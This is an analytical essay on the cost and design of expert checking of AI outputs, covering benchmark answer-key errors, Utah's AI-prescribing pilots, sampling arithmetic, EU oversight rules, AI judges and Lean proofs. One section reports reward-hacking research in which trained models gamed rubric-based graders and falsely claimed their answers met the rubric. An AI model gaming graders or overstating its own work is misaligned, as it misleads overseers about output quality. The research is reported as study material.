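Errors distort comparisons less when scores are far below the ceiling. Zhai and colleagues found that correcting HLE raised all seven models' scores without changing their order. The gaps between models changed more, with DeepSeek-V3.2 trailing Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.1 points on the original test and 2.4 on the corrected one. A developer might reasonably have paid more for Claude because of the original gap, but not for the smaller one.

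Wrong answer keys have more serious consequences when a score triggers a safety measure. Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards once a model scores 85% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows everything on the test scores about 80%, and the developer never adds the safeguards. OpenAI says that it uses test results in its safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Better keys would remove this risk. A developer could also have specialists review the questions that its best model fails before relying on the score.

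### Occupations without a test

Auditors can find wrong answers in a test, but they have nothing to check if an occupation has no test. Mercor looked for such gaps by comparing 29 AI benchmarks with a US government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. It counted a task as covered if at least five test questions matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 occupations had at least one covered task.

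Coverage varies widely between fields. Among computing and mathematical occupations, 29 of 36 had a covered task, compared with 5 of 7 in law, 15 of 60 in science and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Six of the 22 job families had no covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Five questions are also a low standard, because a model that fails a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of getting all five right.

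Mercor's figures probably understate how much testing exists. It left out tests that the best models had already mastered and tests that ask for an answer instead of a finished piece of work. The second rule would exclude a test like HealthBench, which grades replies in medical conversations. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks from each job family, and it used an AI judge to match questions to tasks. The company warns that its results are provisional. It also makes and sells tests, so it benefits if customers think they need more.

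The pattern of gaps suggests that demand matters more than a shortage of experts. Among jobs that AI is likely to affect, benchmarks better cover those on which employers spend more in total wages. They cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could affect all three jobs about equally. Legal secretaries would surely be cheaper to hire than lawyers, so developers probably haven't tried to hire them.

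Filling the gaps with five questions for each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks would cost about $89 million. That assumes about 89,000 questions at $1,000 each, a price within the range that Barber and Denain report for training tasks. The total is a little over 1% of the $7 billion a year that willdepue estimates developers spend at data vendors. The real cost could be lower, because one question can cover several tasks and much physical work can't be tested this way. It could be higher if the questions needed the repeated checking that HLE lacked.

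### Unqualified contributors on an expert project

A developer may pay for experts and get people without the expertise. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal Scale AI documents that *Inc.* magazine obtained in 2025. They concern "Bulba Experts", a project to train Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Experts in various fields were supposed to do the work, but the documents describe large amounts of "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT.

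A former manager who reviewed submissions told *Inc.* that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also said there weren't enough people to track down everyone who submitted worthless work, and that Scale AI had once sent the manager's team 800 spammers. Many contributors got paid anyway, according to former contractors, and some whom Scale AI removed came back by disguising their location.

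A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies. According to the company, the documents show that it had clear safeguards to find and remove spam before anything reached customers.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still filter most of it out. The documents don't include an error rate for the work that Google received, so they are much weaker evidence of harm than an audit. To measure the harm, Google would have had to ask independent specialists to check a random sample of the delivered work.

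Poor procedure is the most direct explanation for what the former staff describe. Checking a degree takes far less time than checking a year of someone's work, and a vendor that skips this check risks the adverse selection Akerlof described. One former contributor said that Scale AI "just hired everybody who could breathe". A shortage could also have contributed if the company couldn't find enough qualified people at the rate it offered and accepted others to meet Google's demand.

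Some attempted remedies could have made experts harder to find. According to *Inc.*, internal memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes every doctor, lawyer and physicist in those countries along with some spammers.

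## Records from use: human oversight with few qualified reviewers

Some organisations that use AI systems record how many outputs a qualified person checks and how often that person disagrees with the system. These records cover real cases at the scale of actual use, which experiments and audits seldom do. But companies usually compile them about their own products and rarely follow up with everyone affected, so an error that the reviewer misses may reach the people who rely on the system without ever appearing in the records.

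### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the service starts at $4.99 a month, and physicians review the system's work in three stages. Patients answer questions about their health and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

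ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

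ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages slightly differently. In its account, one physician approves each prescription in the first stage, reviews are daily in the second, and a sample is reviewed weekly in the third.

To reach the next stage, the system has to agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state has to approve the move in writing. One hundred patients are too few to test either standard well. A system that agreed with physicians only 93% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% on the first 100 prescriptions. If it seriously harmed one patient in 50, it would have a 13% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100.

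Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. The company also says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If those patients resembled the ones in Utah, the earlier tests are better evidence of agreement than the first stage can be. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because physicians and the system may make the same mistakes.

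Nolla also has a financial reason to be careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Both provisions should lead it to budget more for verification.

### What a sample can catch

In the third stage, most prescriptions reach patients without any physician seeing them. If an error occurs in a share p of cases and a physician checks n cases at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

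1 − (1 − p)^n

For an error that occurs once in 200 cases, 50 checks give 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%.

| Cases checked | Error in 1 case in 20 | Error in 1 case in 200 | Error in 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% | 5% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 63% | 18% |
| 600 | Over 99% | 95% | 45% |

Checking a small sample therefore works well for finding common faults but poorly for finding rare ones. The table's figures apply only if the physician recognises every error. A physician who notices only 80% of errors would have an 18% chance, not 22%, of finding the one-in-200 error in 50 checks.

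The number of cases checked matters much more than the percentage. A 10% sample would be 50 cases if Nolla issued 500 prescriptions a month, and 500 cases if it issued 5,000. A sample of 500 would have a 92% chance of including an error that occurs once in 200 prescriptions. A fixed percentage therefore gives the weakest check when a service has few patients.

Random checks can also find a fault too late to protect most of the patients it affects. At 500 prescriptions a month, nine months of 10% samples would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of these errors. By then the system would have issued 4,500 prescriptions, about 22 of them wrong, and the checks would have missed about 20 of those. A physician also reviews every case with a side effect, so patients' reports might reveal some of the missed errors.

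When a physician finds an error, the next step should be to check more cases, because one error in 50 cases is consistent with an overall rate anywhere from about one in 2,000 to one in ten. If the error has a cause that other cases share, such as a question that patients misunderstand, the company can search its records for everyone affected, but an isolated error gives it much less to search for.

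### Choosing which cases to check

A physician can find more errors in the same number of checks if warning signs show which prescriptions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose one prescription in ten has a warning sign, such as contradictory answers about the patient's other medicines, and 4% of those prescriptions are wrong. If the overall error rate is still one in 200, only about one in 900 of the others is wrong. Checking 50 prescriptions with the warning sign gives an 87% chance of finding an error, compared with 22% for 50 chosen at random.

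Using every check this way would be a mistake, because the warning signs may miss a whole type of error. If a physician checks 40 prescriptions with the warning sign and 10 without it, the chance falls only from 87% to 81%. The 10 might reveal a problem the company didn't anticipate, though they are too few to rule one out.

Utah's first prescribing pilot, which began in January 2026, relies on the AI system to pick out difficult cases. Doctronic, a company, uses the system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In its reply to critics, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said the system must send a case to a physician if it is complex or contains conflicting information. This works only if the system detects the difficulty. If it fails to identify an interaction between two drugs, it won't refer a patient for taking both.

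Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing the system's decisions. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians thought 31% of the system's referrals for clinical reasons were overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would save physicians' time but could let through more cases that need a physician.

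When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician approved. A fairer test would send some of those to a second physician too. The choice of figure matters because 97% would meet a 95% standard like Nolla's and 91% would not.

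Utah has set a higher standard for another company, Legion. A physician reviews Legion's first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives them, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement, which allows at most four disagreements. A physician reviews the next 1,000 requests after the pharmacy receives them, and the department requires more than 99% agreement.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

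Physicians and consumer advocates have objected to the plan to reduce review. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and called for the state to suspend the pilot. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes sampling, but whether sampling is dangerous depends on how often the system is wrong, how much harm an error does, and how quickly the company can correct it.

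### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on who may oversee an AI system that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design must help overseers understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

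The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers (the organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals and banks) to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan.
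- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU postponed both dates in 2026 because technical standards and the national bodies needed to apply the rules were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The same law weakened a general duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding.

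Neither article specifies who should pay for competent oversight. In practice, the deployer pays first because it has to find the reviewers. A hospital could try to offset this cost by negotiating a lower price from the developer, but the Act doesn't require the developer to contribute to reviewers' pay.

The Act also sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases one person may handle. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could name an experienced cardiologist as its overseer and give her ten seconds per case. A regulator might decide that she lacked the "necessary support" or that such oversight wasn't effective, but it is unclear from the wording how much time is enough. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisation chart and assume that it satisfies the rule, although a chart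 can only show that a qualified person is responsible, not whether she has enough time to review the cases.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna had qualified reviewers, but they had almost no time for each claim. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a computer system that compared a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

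Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system helps to pay doctors faster and sorts claims by their codes without using AI. The case is still relevant to AI oversight because the doctors were approving decisions that a machine had prepared. Even three minutes was too little for many of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A shortage of doctors can't explain why Cigna's doctors spent only 1.2 seconds on each denial. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 doctors working full time for two months. At $150 an hour, those hours would cost $3.75 million, or $12.50 per claim. Cigna could have found 75 more doctors in a country with so many, if it had been willing to pay them.

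Many of these claims may not have needed even five minutes of a doctor's time. If a code rules out payment under any circumstances, neither a longer review nor the doctor's signature adds anything, and the signature can give patients the false impression that somebody has considered their case.

### Volunteers and worthless bug reports

For years, the project behind curl, a free program that moves data across the internet, paid people who found security faults in its code. Its maintainers wanted to read every report carefully but received too many bad ones. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible text about faults that didn't exist. Only about 5% of all the reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability.

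A team of seven, mostly volunteers, handled the reports. Three or four of them looked at each one, spending between half an hour and three hours each. Even at three people and half an hour each, 20 reports take 30 hours of skilled work and would contain about one real vulnerability. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote that some colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, which one false report can use up. He ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

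AI caused only part of the overload, since Stenberg classed fewer than half of the incorrect reports as AI slop. But with chatbots, a convincing report now takes far less work to write than to check. The payments made this imbalance worse because they went to the people who sent reports, not to those who checked them. Ending the payments gives people less reason to send false reports, but also less reason to look for real faults.

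The project was receiving about two reports a week. By Stenberg's estimates, together they took 3 to 24 hours of the team's time each week, or at most about 60% of a full-time job. Few people know curl's code well enough to do this work, so the project couldn't hire a replacement quickly. In the longer run, the shortage is mostly a matter of money, because a company that depends on curl could pay an existing maintainer for more hours or pay a good programmer to learn the code over several months.

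### When a sample is the better use of experts

The case for a real shortage of people is stronger in Utah. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projection that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and survey data showing that new patients in large cities wait about 26 days for an appointment. Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also describes the problems behind the Doctronic pilot as real, including a growing shortage of clinicians in rural areas.

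The acne service's low price may limit review more than the supply of physicians does. If a physician takes three minutes to review a prescription and costs $150 an hour, each review costs $7.50. A patient pays only $4.99 a month, so Nolla probably could not have every prescription reviewed at that price. Reviewing one in ten would cost an average of 75 cents across all prescriptions. According to the published descriptions, the reviewers must be licensed physicians but do not have to be dermatologists, so Nolla can choose from a much larger group.

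Keeping the price low is a reasonable ground for checking less. Some patients who could afford $4.99 a month would get no treatment if full review made the service cost $15. Checking less also frees physicians for other work. Fadul asked KSL's readers whether they would want dermatologists to be busy with basic acne or to focus on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Reviewing 1,000 acne prescriptions at three minutes each takes 50 hours, and reviewing a 10% sample takes 5. The 45 hours saved are enough for 180 appointments of 15 minutes.

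Those hours help cancer patients only if dermatologists would otherwise have spent them on acne. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI will matter most when it gives people care they would otherwise go without. Treating these people with AI helps them, but it doesn't give dermatologists more time to look for melanoma, because dermatologists weren't seeing them anyway.

Careful review of a sample can reveal errors that hurried review of everything would miss. In the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 denials, they could have done 1,200 reviews of five minutes each. If one denial in 200 had been wrong in a way a careful doctor could see, 1,200 random reviews would almost certainly have included at least one. Doctors signing a denial every 1.2 seconds would be unlikely to notice any. Cigna could then have looked for similar cases and corrected them. Neither the sample nor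 the batch signatures would have satisfied a law that requires a review for each patient.

Sampling makes most sense when errors do little harm and the company can reverse them. The wrong acne cream will usually irritate the skin until the patient stops using it, but the wrong dose of apixaban can lead to a stroke before the monthly sample is due. An anticoagulation clinic could have a physician approve every dose for patients who meet at least one of the three conditions in the halving rule, or whose weight or kidney results are missing. The physician could then check a random sample of the rest. This way, a physician would always review the 82-year-old man's dose, and the random checks might find patients whose age or weight the clinic had recorded wrongly.

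## Trials of ways to get more from each expert hour

Checking a sample saves expert time by leaving most of the output unread. Researchers have also tried to make each expert hour cover more output. An expert can write criteria that a computer applies, use AI to find errors faster, correct an AI judge's grades, or only rule out the answers that fall in her own field.

### Criteria that physicians write once

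A rubric saves more time the more answers the AI judge grades with it. Suppose a physician needs an hour to write a rubric for the apixaban question and five minutes to grade one answer herself. The rubric saves her time if there are more than 12 answers to grade. With 1,000 answers, one hour of writing replaces about 83 hours of grading.

This works only if the AI judge applies the criteria as a physician would. For OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, physicians read chatbots' replies and marked whether each met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, who disagreed 22.5% of the time. The physicians marked "met" 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

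OpenAI scored its AI judge, GPT-4.1, using macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". A perfect judge would score 1, while one that always answers "met" would score about 0.44 despite being right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same data, while physicians scored 0.672 when compared with their colleagues.

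On this task, an AI judge can stand in for one physician about as well as another physician could. But one AI judge may grade every answer, so its biases would affect the whole test, while those of many physicians partly cancel out. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on general ones, so a developer can't correct for the difference by adding a constant to the score.

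Better questions could also save physicians' time. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. An example is an apixaban question that doesn't say why the man takes the drug. But fixing such questions would help only a little, because these faults explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

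### What happens when a model trains on a rubric

A rubric that works well for testing a model can work badly for training one, because the model may learn to earn points without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 science questions. The points came from a cheap AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and from a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three leading models regraded the answers, but its grades didn't affect the training.

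Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had just started to meet, according to the judge. With the weaker judge, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these in medicine at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields and didn't trend upwards.

Many mistakes involved criteria with several parts. If a criterion requires an answer to give the full dose and explain why age alone doesn't lower it, a judge may award the points to an answer that gives only the dose. The cheap judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Paying for a better judge therefore reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Physicians could make some of them less likely by writing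 a separate criterion for each claim.

Even accurate grading didn't guarantee better answers. After the model's medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.9 points less concise.

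Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose an answer gives the man the right apixaban dose, explains it and covers missed tablets, but also tells him to stop taking the drug whenever he bruises. The answer loses points for this dangerous advice only if a physician wrote a criterion against it.

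The experiment is weaker evidence about rubrics written by physicians, because an automated system generated the training rubrics and AI models rather than physicians judged the final answers. But HealthBench's criteria have a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on what an answer includes.

Models can also learn to praise their own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the question asked for. After 600 training steps, all eight of its answers got full marks on 41.2% of questions. This kind of training compares answers to the same question, so the model could no longer learn anything from the rubric on those questions. To counter false claims, the researchers made the judge quote the text that supported each point.

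Other remedies try to avoid using more expert time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, partly because writing extra penalties is expensive. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither replaces a physician who reads the model's answers after training and notices a new kind of bad advice. Reading 50 answers after each of five rounds of training would take only about 21 hours, at five minutes per answer.

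### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, so nobody needs an AI judge's opinion of it. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote a version for the proof checker Lean in 24 days.

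The agents wrote 43.1 million lines of code, and the work exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom had to resolve 34 that were more noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a fault in a published argument for one part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved it another way. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, whereas a referee who reads a few hundred pages of such a proof has little chance of finding every gap.

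People still have to check what the computer has proved. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), Lean can't check whether the statement in the code is the one its author meant to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His two lines of code look like the theorem but allow a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it accepts the statement itself.

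About 5,600 lines in the statement of Axiom's theorem contain the definitions that matter. At two minutes per line, a group theorist would need about 187 hours to read them, compared with 15,000 hours to referee the original 15,000 pages at an hour each. But the remaining work needs people who know the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and few people do.

The proof is strong evidence that the definitions are right. If the code had described the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest of the 26, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof of it could pass. A definition that is too broad is harder to detect, because a list with extra groups can still be complete. Human readers' time is best spent looking for that kind of mistake.

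A reader also has to compare the code with the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard wrote in a Xena post that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Software can do part of this checking once an expert has approved a statement. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, describes a tool that confirms that a finished proof establishes exactly the approved statement and uses only permitted assumptions.

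Lean catches invalid steps, but an AI model that writes both the definitions and the proof can make the same mistake about a concept in both. The method also applies to little of what data vendors buy, since nobody can formally define what makes an explanation clear to a patient.

### AI help for human reviewers

Checking an error that someone has pointed out usually takes less time than finding it. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs to the people who reviewed ChatGPT's code. Newer projects use AI agents to search material too long for anyone to read.

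*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) examines how closely the 13-million-line proof that Anthropic released in September 2026 follows the mathematical papers behind it. For selected parts of each paper, one AI agent listed the differences between the paper and the code. A second agent checked that list against both and challenged apparent mismatches, which led to corrections. Asher found that some intermediate results were narrower in the code than in the papers, but none of the differences established a mathematical error. The audit didn't measure how many differences both agents missed.

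In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They first read samples themselves and worked out categories of failure. Two AI models then labelled 1,000 conversations, compared results and refined their approach while the researchers supervised. One of the models then labelled the full set. A person spending five minutes on each conversation would need more than four years of full-time work to read them all.

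According to the AI labels, 63% of the conversations involved a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of noticing. If that's right, a developer can't rely on user complaints to reduce its need for experts, because a user who believes an error, such as a patient told the wrong dose, has no reason to complain.

The accuracy of the labels is uncertain because Potts and Sudhof measured how often the two models agreed, not how often they were right. When the models read the conversations, they agreed 86% of the time on whether there was a failure and whether the user's messages showed it. When they saw only a summary of tags that AI models had attached to each conversation, agreement rose to 94%, and the researchers chose this method. But two models that work from the same summary will tend to agree even if it leaves out the mistake. The researchers also used models much more capable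 than the ones they were checking, an advantage that a developer testing its best model doesn't have.

AI help can also change where reviewers look. Suppose a physician reads 100 wrong answers and finds 70 of the errors on her own. An AI critic flags 80 of the 100. If she reads only what the critic flags and confirms 95% of those errors, she finds 76 in less time. But she misses all 20 errors that the critic didn't flag, about 14 of which she would have found by reading everything. If the critic and the model have learnt the same outdated dosing rule, those 20 are the errors the developer most needs a physician to find.

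A trial could give some physicians a critic's notes and others none, then record how long they take and which errors they find. It should include errors that the critic is known to miss. In everyday use, having physicians read some answers before they see the critic's notes would protect against those errors, but it would save less time.

### AI judges compared with specialists

A developer saves the most expert time by having an AI judge grade alone. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same written guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. With direct instructions, four models matched the experts' labels on 64% to 69% of items on average. Within law, they matched 84% to 87% of labels on one task and 43% to 47% on another.

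The researchers also had three models discuss their answers. Discussion improved accuracy and brought the models to almost perfect agreement, although many of their answers were still wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when another model had the right one. The models are now old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones. Agreement still doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because when models share a mistake, there is no disagreement to discuss.

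In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 413 business problems, such as staffing decisions that depend on German works council rules. They recruited 47 experts and paid them a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in their countries. The experts wrote the problems, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer would do. Two experts then graded six models' answers to each problem. This took each expert about five hours per problem, and all the grading together took more than 4,000 hours.

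The researchers also had an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, do the same grading. When two experts ranked the six answers to a problem, they put about 67% of pairs of answers in the same order, going by the published correlations and ignoring ties. The AI judge agreed with an individual expert on about 74% of pairs and with the experts' average on about 77%. It ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts did.

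| Model | Experts' rating (1 to 5) | AI judge's rating (1 to 5) | Checklist items met, experts | Checklist items met, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

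Arnal and colleagues don't think these results make AI judges a good replacement for experts. The judge exaggerated the differences between models, and they argue this inflated its agreement with people. Exaggeration alone can't do that, because the measure they used depends only on the order of the answers. More likely, the judge ranked the models in much the same order on every problem, while individual experts varied more. Such a judge would agree well with the average expert but could miss cases where a usually weak model gave the best answer.

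The AI judge would have been enough for a company that only wanted to know which model was best. It would have been less useful for deciding whether a model was good enough, because it scored Mistral Large more than 10 percentage points lower on the checklists than the experts did. Arnal and colleagues tested only one AI judge, so another might have matched the experts more closely.

They could also have saved expert hours without an AI judge. They drew smaller samples from their own results and found that 150 problems would have been more than enough to rank the six models reliably. Two experts spending five hours each per problem would then have needed 1,500 hours, more than 60% fewer. The full set is still useful for comparing results in narrower fields, such as finance, which had only 74 problems.

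Before relying on an AI judge, a developer needs some expert grades to test it against. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number needed. A program draws 20 random sets of answers and calculates how closely the judge agrees with other AI models on each. Experts then grade the set where that agreement is closest to its level across all the answers. This method needed 32.5% fewer expert grades than grading a random set. In one medical case, it saved up to $1,041.67, or about two hours of an oncologist's time at $500 an hour.

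The method assumes that where the judge's agreement with other models is typical, its agreement with experts is typical too. That could fail if all the models make the same mistake about some answers. They would then agree on those answers, and nothing would prompt the program to include them in the experts' set.

### Correcting many AI grades with a few expert ones

An AI judge that is too lenient can still be useful if a developer knows how lenient it is. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of expert grades to correct the average of many AI grades. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and researchers have since applied it widely to AI testing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for pass-or-fail grades:

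estimated pass rate = AI judge's pass rate on the main set − average of (AI grade − expert grade) on the answers that both graded

Suppose a chatbot has given 10,000 answers about medicines, and a physician grades another 200 chosen at random from the same source. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

- The AI judge passes 8,500 of the 10,000 answers, or 85%.
- Among the 200, the judge passes 18 answers that the physician fails, and fails 4 that she passes. It therefore overstates the pass rate by 14 / 200, or 7 percentage points.
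- The corrected estimate is 85% − 7%, or 78%.

The estimate is right on average, however lenient or strict the judge is. Its margin of error in this example is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the physician's 200 grades alone. Without the AI judge, she would have to grade about 320 answers to be equally precise, so the method saves 120 grades, or 10 hours at five minutes each.

The method saves more time when the expert rarely overrules the AI judge. If the physician had overruled it on only 4 of the 200 answers, each time because it was too lenient, her 200 grades would have given as precise an estimate as about 1,270 grades without the judge. If she had overruled it about equally in each direction on 22.5% of answers, as often as physicians disagreed in HealthBench, the margin of error would have been 6.6 points with the judge and 4.9 without it. The developer would then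 do better to ignore the judge. A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this problem by adjusting how much the AI grades count.

The physician has to grade a random sample of answers. If she grades only those that look suspicious, she will probably find the judge wrong more often than it usually is, and the correction will be too large. A developer also needs new expert grades when the model changes, because a newly trained model may have learnt to exploit the judge, as happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

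Prediction-powered inference corrects for errors that the judge shares with the model, but only if the physician recognises them. It also gives only an average, so the developer learns that about 22% of the answers are wrong but not which ones. That is enough to compare two models or decide whether to release one, but not to help a patient who has already received a wrong answer or to choose which answers to reward in training.

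### Experts who only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can confirm the answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Each question has K possible answers, each from a different field, and only one is correct. The developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is in her field. If she says yes, the developer has the correct answer. If she says no, she has ruled out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1.

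Let A be the model's accuracy on the questions where a specialist rules out an answer. The model is wrong on a share 1 − A of them. Each time it is wrong, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that the specialist has ruled out the answer it chose. The share of questions on which the model picks a ruled-out answer is therefore

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

Suppose there are five possible diagnoses, and the model picks the ruled-out one in 20 of 400 cases. Then r is 5%, and the model's accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%.

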